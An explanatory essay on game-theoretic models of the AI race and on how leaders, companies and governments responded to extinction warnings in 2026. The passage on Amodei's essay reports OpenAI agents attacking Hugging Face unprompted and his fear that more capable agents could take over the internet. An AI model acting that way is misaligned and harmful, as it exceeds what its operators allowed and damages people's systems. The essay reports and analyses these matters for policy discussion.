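Suppose two countries are equal rivals, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, for a payoff of 0.5. A country that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time, but 15% of those wins are catastrophes. Its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which drops below 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Each country then does better to pause if the other does.

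Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. The country's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably win. A country should pause alone only if *C* exceeds about 8.9. The table shows one country's payoff at three levels of *C*.

| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
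| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

At *C* = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma, an example of what Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption", which is any case in which a race is the only stable outcome. At *C* = 5 the countries are in "Trust", where they can settle into either a joint pause or a race. At *C* = 10 they are in "Safe Harmony", where each would pause whatever the other did.

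A fourth situation, "Subversion", can arise only between unequal rivals. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The other country races because this is its best chance to catch up. A responsible leader can therefore make racing more tempting for a rival that is behind.

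For equal rivals, the general conditions are as follows, where *r* is the risk from racing and *B* is *r*/σ, the boost in speed that a country gets by taking that risk:

- Pause if the rival pauses: *C* ≥ *W*(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>)/(2*r*) − 1
- Pause even if the rival races: *C* ≥ (1 − *r*)*W*(e<sup>*B*</sup> − 1)/(2*r*) − 1

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Pauses if its rival does, when *C* exceeds | Pauses alone, when *C* exceeds |
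|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser would lower *W* and make a pause easier to agree on. Uncertainty about whether a sprint would decide the race also helps, because it makes sprinting less attractive. Lower risk makes racing against a paused rival more tempting, but it also means that a country that pauses alone falls less far behind, because countries in this model gain speed only by taking risks.

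The result depends most on *C*, and people could disagree about *C* even if they agreed on every fact. With *W* = 1, a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0 and should race. A president who expects to live comfortably after losing and to gain little personally from winning could have a *C* well above 8.9. Leaders concerned mainly with their own survival might therefore be more willing to pause than those focused on national power, unless they were counting on superintelligence to extend their lives.

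Leaders also act on the danger they perceive, so persuading them could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even if the actual danger stayed the same. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and government summits. These show concern, but none measures *C*, and a government can worry about AI while its *C* is still below 1.6. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

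Each country in the model chooses only once and has no middle option, such as continuing with stricter safety rules. Each country also acts as a single person would, though real governments face elections and internal rivalries. The race ends when one country wins, so a loser cannot later build a dangerous system of its own. One country always wins, so the model doesn't really cover the possibility that superintelligence is out of reach.

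### What if the race lasts for years?

A model from the research organisation RAND gives a similar dividing line but a different view of pausing alone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two equal countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, which stands for the danger of catastrophe. A country that develops at normal speed while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

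(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, a country that accelerates alone has an expected gain of 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is less than 2 and in a trust dilemma if *c* is more than 2.

However large *c* is, neither country benefits from holding back alone, because both bear all of *c* as soon as either accelerates. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, holding back alone lowers the danger slightly, so a bad enough catastrophe can justify it. Whether holding back alone helps probably depends on the kind of danger. A careful country that won the race could prevent a disaster that a reckless winner would have caused, but its restraint would do nothing about a dangerous system that its rival had already built.

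Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 1 in the example above, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 0.11 more per round when both hold back than when it accelerates alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 1 more.

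The profit motive could support safety if careful development produced more reliable products that customers preferred. But customers also pay for the most capable model, so a company or country may well earn more by accelerating. Earnings before AGI arrives would then make restraint harder, even if people expected AGI to be far off.

The threat of retaliation can also sustain restraint. Each country can promise to develop at normal speed until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. If AGI is unlikely to come soon, and both countries do better in each period under joint restraint than in a race, the brief gain from accelerating first isn't worth the lasting loss from the race that follows. The threat only works if each country can tell when the other speeds up.

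The model assumes that both countries agree about the benefits and dangers, but American and Chinese leaders may not. It also assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, extends a model of this race to include existential risks that build up over time and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

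### When would profit-seeking companies slow down?

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, from a pause to full speed. Safety research and institutions advance steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed, and their progress raises the level of capability that AI can reach without risk. Once the leading company passes that level, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

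As an invented example, suppose that developing AI at full speed adds 40 percentage points to a company's annual profit growth and takes 20 from its rival's, and that safety advances half as fast. If both companies race, their profits grow at 20% a year. If both develop AI only as fast as safety advances, their profits grow at 10%. Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, which is worth the risk of disaster if that risk is below 10% a year.

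A company loses more by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. Halving its speed lowers its growth by 20 percentage points, because the rival keeps taking its customers. If the company is ahead, slowing down can still avoid the risk of disaster while its lead lasts, but this is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20% a year.

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | What the companies do |
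|---|---|
| Below 10% | They race, and permanent restraint is not stable |
| 10–20% | They may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 20% | They can hold back, and a permanent race is not stable |

Investors can reduce their risk by spreading their money over many companies, but founders can't reduce the risk to their own lives that way. A founder who feared dying in an AI disaster would therefore want to slow down sooner than an investor who feared only losing money. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that restraint would be easier if companies took account of the harm to society.

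Faster progress on safety makes restraint more likely, because companies then give up less growth by waiting for it. Companies that care more about the long term are also more likely to show restraint, because the danger may increase the longer a race goes on. But if safety is already too far behind, waiting for it takes too long, and the leader races forever. Restraint also requires a leading company to let its rival catch up, which would be hard to justify to shareholders.

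Secrecy makes restraint harder. In the middle range of risk, a company can hold back because it knows that speeding up would make its rival speed up too. But companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, so a company that sped up in secret could build a lead before its rival noticed and keep it in the race that followed.

The higher the risk, the longer companies could hide their progress before restraint broke down. With the figures above, and companies that discount future profits at 30% a year, restraint would hold at a 15% yearly risk even if each company could hide its progress for about three years. At 11%, restraint would break down if they could hide their progress for more than about six months. Below 10%, it would fail even without secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal research.

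Openness therefore reduces the danger here, whereas it increased the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In that older model, teams choose once, and learning that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. In the newer one, teams can respond to each other, so seeing that a rival is keeping its promise to hold back gives them a reason to do the same.

If companies can stop but not restart, each may wait for the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh studied this case in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026). When the danger is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop only if its rival does. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop.

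*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* considers only two companies, and neither can speed up progress on safety by spending money on it. Its race also has no finish line, so it leaves out the hope of winning outright, which many people fear will drive the final stage of a race.

### Why might a company race at a loss?

More companies can make matters worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI makes each of them worse off on average.

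Racing can still be rational, because a company that quits remains exposed to the danger. Suppose five equally matched companies are racing to build AGI, again with invented figures. AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case every company loses 50. Otherwise, the winner gets 100. A company in the race has a one in five chance of winning, so it can expect 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50, or −15. If it quits and the others carry on just as dangerously, it can expect −25. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms in this position "may as well participate".

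The head of an AI company could therefore sincerely believe that the race is a terrible idea, ask for regulation and keep building. The request can be both sincere and self-interested, because a rule would also bind the company's competitors. In the same way, a selfish citizen might vote for a tax to pay for safety while refusing to donate.

A company that could convincingly commit to slowing down would lead its competitors to do the same, and all could benefit. Mergers could also help by reducing the number of competitors. Limiting each company's computing power has less predictable effects. When there are few companies, giving them more resources may make AGI safer, because they can put more into both speed and safety.

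### The case for racing

Some people support a race because they think the danger is very small. If they are right, trust between the sides won't stop the race, because at least one side would break an agreement even if it knew the other was keeping it. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, both sides may prefer a race to a joint pause if the risk is low enough and the gain from winning outweighs the harm from losing, in which case there is no dilemma to solve. Someone who accepts LeCun's estimate that the risk is under 0.01% could reasonably see a pause as a serious mistake.

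Others take the danger seriously but fear a rival's rule more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." Someone who expects a hostile government to use superintelligence to dominate the world permanently might accept a considerable risk of extinction to prevent that. Chinese leaders can make the same argument about an American victory. Katzke and Futerman point out that Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which gives China and Russia good reason to worry.

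Racers also argue that holding back is pointless if a rival won't. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites this as evidence that an American pause would give China an advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer these arguments by lowering two of the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, the payoff when both sides race falls from 2 to 1, because a hurried race leaves less time for safety research, new laws and talks to prevent a war. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. A rival only slightly behind could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. Ratings in 2025 generally put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on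 a five-level scale, far below the level needed to keep out a determined government.

With these payoffs, a side gets 3 whether it races or holds back, as long as its rival holds back. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better when the rival races. The changes weaken the case for racing, but they would create a case for restraint only if racing alone were worth less than 3.

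The better part of their reply is that a country's actions can affect its rival's choice. A country that races may convince its rival that it must race too, and so create the threat it feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved freely between countries and anyone could download many leading models. That claim is harder to maintain now that Ferguson and Tan both describe a race between the superpowers, but a race that started recently may be easier to stop than one that was always inevitable.

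### Could rivals check that the other had stopped?

Governments that want a joint pause still need to know whether the other side is keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman into why arms control treaties are so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but a state will refuse inspections that could also reveal things that threaten its security. If every inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much, two states may keep arming even though both would prefer a treaty.

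Inspection works best for technology that looks different in military and civilian use and isn't spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman accept this, but think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to tell apart from ordinary AI, and that nobody would depend on superintelligence before it was built. They suggest keeping the computers used for such a project separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one site without learning about the other.

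This is probably too optimistic. If superintelligence comes from making general-purpose models steadily better, the same data centres, researchers and methods could serve both an ordinary product and a forbidden project. Inspectors would then need to know what a company was training and how capable the model had become. Fudenberg and Koh want evaluators to track similar information, but companies would be reluctant to show it to competitors, and governments would be even more reluctant to show it to rival governments.

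Verification would be enough only in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, states would also need to punish cheating severely enough that no state would gain from it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few concrete proposals exist for punishing a major power this severely. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs if a state believed its survival was at stake.

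States could instead threaten to sabotage or bomb each other's most advanced AI projects, an approach its supporters call mutual assured AI malfunction. No state would have to trust a rival, but one might attack a data centre because it had misjudged what was inside, and the conflict could become nuclear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect such threats to work only for a while. As chips and methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build a dangerous system, so they will rely less on the enormous data centres that a rival can find and destroy.

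## Has the appeal to shared survival changed minds or policy?

American and Soviet leaders faced a similar problem, because each side wanted to defeat the other but a nuclear war would have killed people on both sides. Scientists and politicians appealed to this shared danger for decades, and the two governments eventually destroyed thousands of weapons. Some AI researchers cite this as a reason for hope, though the appeal worked slowly and other factors contributed a lot.

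### The nuclear precedent

In July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Nine other scientists signed it. They wrote as human beings rather than as citizens of any country, and told both sides of the Cold War that "all, equally, are in peril." They asked governments to renounce war altogether, because they expected countries at war to break any promise not to use hydrogen bombs.

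The manifesto led to a series of meetings between scientists from both sides, starting in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. At these meetings, American and Soviet experts could discuss arms control in private, which helped prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the arms race went on, and the number of warheads in the world grew from around 3,000 when Russell spoke to about 70,000 in 1986.

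By then the leaders themselves were making the argument. In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Two years later they signed a treaty to eliminate a class of land-based missiles, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them.

Fear of nuclear war did influence Reagan. After watching *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, he wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed." But Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending to rescue the Soviet economy, millions of people had protested against the missiles, and the treaty let each side inspect the other's bases. It is hard to say how much the two leaders would have agreed on without these other factors.

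The same statement had much less effect when the five main nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and its leaders went on to make nuclear threats.

AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but nobody has seen an AI takeover, and experts disagree about whether one is likely. Avoiding a nuclear war also meant giving up very little, while slowing AI could delay new medicines and reduce profits.

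The Geneva statement was also easier to accept because it concerned the use of weapons. Both countries could agree that a nuclear war was unwinnable and still keep thousands of warheads to deter one. A similar promise about superintelligence would have to cover building it, so the companies and governments closest to doing so would have to change their plans at once.

### Do warnings about extinction persuade the public?

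Many Americans were worried about AI before the events of 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May 2023, 61% thought AI could threaten the future of humanity, and 22% disagreed. In a YouGov poll in June 2025, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The questions differed, so these figures don't show that concern fell.

People may also support strict rules without thinking extinction is likely. In an October 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so its poll calls for some caution.

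Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of warnings in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risk from AI, its present effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

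Warnings can change what people say in a survey. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern soon after people read a few headlines, so their result doesn't show whether anyone would vote differently a year later or accept slower progress. They varied the kind of risk but not whose interest was at stake, so they didn't test whether "AI could kill you" works better than "AI could kill future generations".

In survey experiments with 6,850 Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic, Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021, *Don't get it or don't spread it*) told participants that precautions would protect them personally, protect the public, or do both. In mid-March 2020, the appeal to the public good increased people's intentions to take precautions more than the appeal to self-interest did. By late April, the three messages worked about equally well.

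This is a reason not to assume that selfish reasons always persuade best. But precautions against Covid-19 protected the people who took them, whereas a voter's support for AI safety barely protects that voter. And surveys of ordinary Americans are weak evidence of what would move the head of an AI company.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about attention. Coxon's resignation post had reached 172 million views by 17 September, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk that grew when company leaders called for a slowdown. Views are a poor measure of how many minds the post changed, because someone can read a post about extinction and disbelieve it.

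### The statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was purely an appeal to shared survival, but it required no specific action from the signatories, and their companies kept building more capable systems.

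An open letter two months earlier had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

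The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Its reasons included lost jobs, lost freedom, national security and extinction. Hinton signed, as did celebrities and politicians from the American left and right. The heads of the leading AI companies, which were trying to build superintelligence, did not sign, although several had signed the 2023 statement that AI might cause extinction.

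### Has China made the same appeal?

Chinese officials have often described AI safety as a common interest. In October 2023, the government's Global AI Governance Initiative called AI governance a task that all countries share and that affects the future of humanity. The following month, China joined the United States, Britain and others in the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

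China also had national reasons to use this language. The 2023 initiative opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI, a clear reference to American limits on selling advanced chips. A government that is behind in chips can gain from cooperation even if it thinks the danger is small.

Scientists from both sides have been more explicit about survival. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao wrote that cooperation had helped avert nuclear disaster during the Cold War and that humanity needed to coordinate again. In Venice that September, Chinese and Western scientists called for governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Like the early Pugwash meetings, these meetings have given rivals' experts a way to talk but haven't stopped the race.

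Governments have agreed on a few narrow points. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praises in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, and neither side has to slow its AI development to use it.

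### How did company leaders respond to Coxon?

Coxon resigned out of concern for shared survival, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He gave up a job at a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (*'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

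At least one politician, Senator Bernie Sanders, took up the argument. He said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, because the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that a movement called Team Human began campaigning for an international agreement to slow AI.

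Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after the resignation. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was now helping to build its successors, and progress might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

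Amodei proposed three steps:

1. AI companies would let outside evaluators work in their offices with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

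Both reasons concern a danger to everyone. But Amodei also reassured readers that companies could coordinate "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." This reassurance makes the plan easier for American companies and officials to accept, but less attractive to China, whose leaders would have to help preserve an American lead.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Not everyone in the industry agreed. The table uses statements that the Associated Press collected and Huamani (2026) published in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. The last column is a judgement about what each leader was appealing to.

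| Leader | Coordinated slowdown? | Reason given | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes, without stopping | "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" | Shared danger, placed above national advantage |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Yes | "Dario is right"; he says he has long been "sounding the alarm" | Shared danger |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes, with details to settle | The direction is right for a "critical moment"; he wants a standards body to test models | Shared danger and national security |
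| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Yes, but a handful of companies should not control it | AI that doesn't help humanity and stay under human control is "not worth pursuing" | Human control and wider representation |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No | Each company already has the incentive to be safe, and faces "significant liability" | The company's own interest |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No | Market forces are enough, without new laws | The company's own interest |

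Zuckerberg and Huang also appeal to self-interest, but to argue against coordination. Customers and courts do give companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but they couldn't punish a company for the extinction Coxon feared.

Altman took one step that might cost OpenAI money when he said it would not sell shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the decision did not leave it short of money, and it didn't commit OpenAI to building anything more slowly.

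Anthropic went ahead with its own plans to go public. In its leaked prospectus, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also described how it could become worth more than $2 trillion. Companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong there, so the warning isn't strong evidence of fear. It does show that executives expected investors to buy shares despite the warning.

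### The White House accord

The Trump administration at first treated AI as a contest. In its July 2025 action plan, it wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, and officials wanted few restrictions on companies so that America would win.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. Meta and Nvidia could sign despite opposing a slowdown because none of these commitments limits how fast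 a company may develop AI.

The signatories said their purpose was "to build a positive future for the American people and the world", in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). This reads as an appeal to public confidence and good business. Fear probably played a part too. The promise to stop models from hacking followed incidents at three of the companies that signed (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

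Mascellino also notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility". In December, Reuters reported that the companies had until the end of the month to form the internal teams and hire the auditors. Doing so would put part of the accord into practice, though auditors cost very little compared with delaying a model.

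### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

Here a leading company delayed training and lost time to competitors, though no law required it to, which is stronger evidence than any statement. But the sacrifice was small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

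Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for slowing down but not stopping. In *Part 2* he called this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", but thought that care could make the danger very small. Against stopping, he cited AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and added that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Anthropic makes the same case about national advantage, arguing that democracies must lead in developing AI, in an analysis of where the United States and China might stand in 2028.

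Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop." The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that the company had earlier removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. The newer promise deserves less weight than that pledge did, because a sentence in an essay is easier to abandon than a commitment in a charter.

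### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has come closest among heads of government to treating control of AI as an interest all countries share. At the United Nations he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump had told the same meeting hours earlier he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. The White House feared that restrictions would help Asian competitors catch up.

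Burnham gave a more detailed reason to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, quoting a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far it would go. Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

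His principle, published by the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. It addresses disempowerment more than extinction. Other governments may find this easier to accept, because a president who doubts that AI will kill anyone can still object to losing power to it.

Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a Manchester Compact in 2027. It would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies to report incidents, and for independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The compact is still a proposal. Britain has less to lose from strict rules than the United States or China, whose companies lead the field, and it gains standing by bringing them together. The test will be whether either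 country accepts a commitment that slows its companies.

### Do the warnings serve the people who give them?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it helps their business. The warnings make their products sound very powerful, and could lead to strict rules that keep new competitors out. In 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. In 2025, Sacks similarly called Anthropic's warnings a strategy of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

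Karpf (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly by making competitors adopt tests and audits it already carries out. Karpf would rather the government enforce existing laws aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

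Karpf's objection to evaluators inside companies is the most practical. Bank supervisors have authority because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose large fines. A company that invites evaluators in could revoke their access whenever they became inconvenient. Many evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at the company if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them earned, and the money to match staff pay would probably come from people with an interest in the company's success. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before its collapse.

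Amodei partly answered this two months later by asking for laws requiring embedded evaluators, audits and speed limits. Such laws would stop a company from dismissing its evaluators at will, but they wouldn't settle who pays the evaluators, and Anthropic would still have helped write the rules that govern it.

The wider charge that warnings about AI are self-serving doesn't easily fit Coxon, who left a paid job in the industry to give his, or academics who have no product to sell. Some rules also exempt the small companies that critics say they would crush. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A limit on the speed of AI development could still benefit the leading company, unless that company had to slow down enough for others to catch up.

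Mixed motives don't make a warning false, either. Mok thinks the leaders' concern must be real at some level, but that competition, money and politics also shaped what they said in September. Readers can allow for this by giving more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. A company that limits itself first gives stronger evidence of concern than one that calls for limits on everyone, and by that standard the six-week delay counts for more than all the endorsements.

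### Does talk of a common fate hide unequal harms?

Other critics object to the word "everyone". In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied to the call for a six-month pause. They argued that talk of an imagined apocalypse distracts from the harm AI companies already do by exploiting workers, taking people's work without payment, and concentrating power in a few hands. On this view, an appeal to humanity as a whole lets executives present themselves as fellow victims of a danger they are creating.

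The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are good evidence against one part of the critics' argument, since headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce people's concern about present harms. But the experiments tested members of the public, and the critics also worry about legislators, journalists and funders, who have limited time. If a parliament spends a month on superintelligence, it has a month less for workers' rights, even if its members care about both.

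The nuclear case supports both the critics and their opponents. Russell and Einstein wrote that all were equally in peril, but testing had harmed some people far more than others. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exposed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to dangerous fallout, and Soviet tests contaminated villages in Kazakhstan. But the 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests above ground, which protected the people living near the test sites more than anyone in Washington or Moscow.
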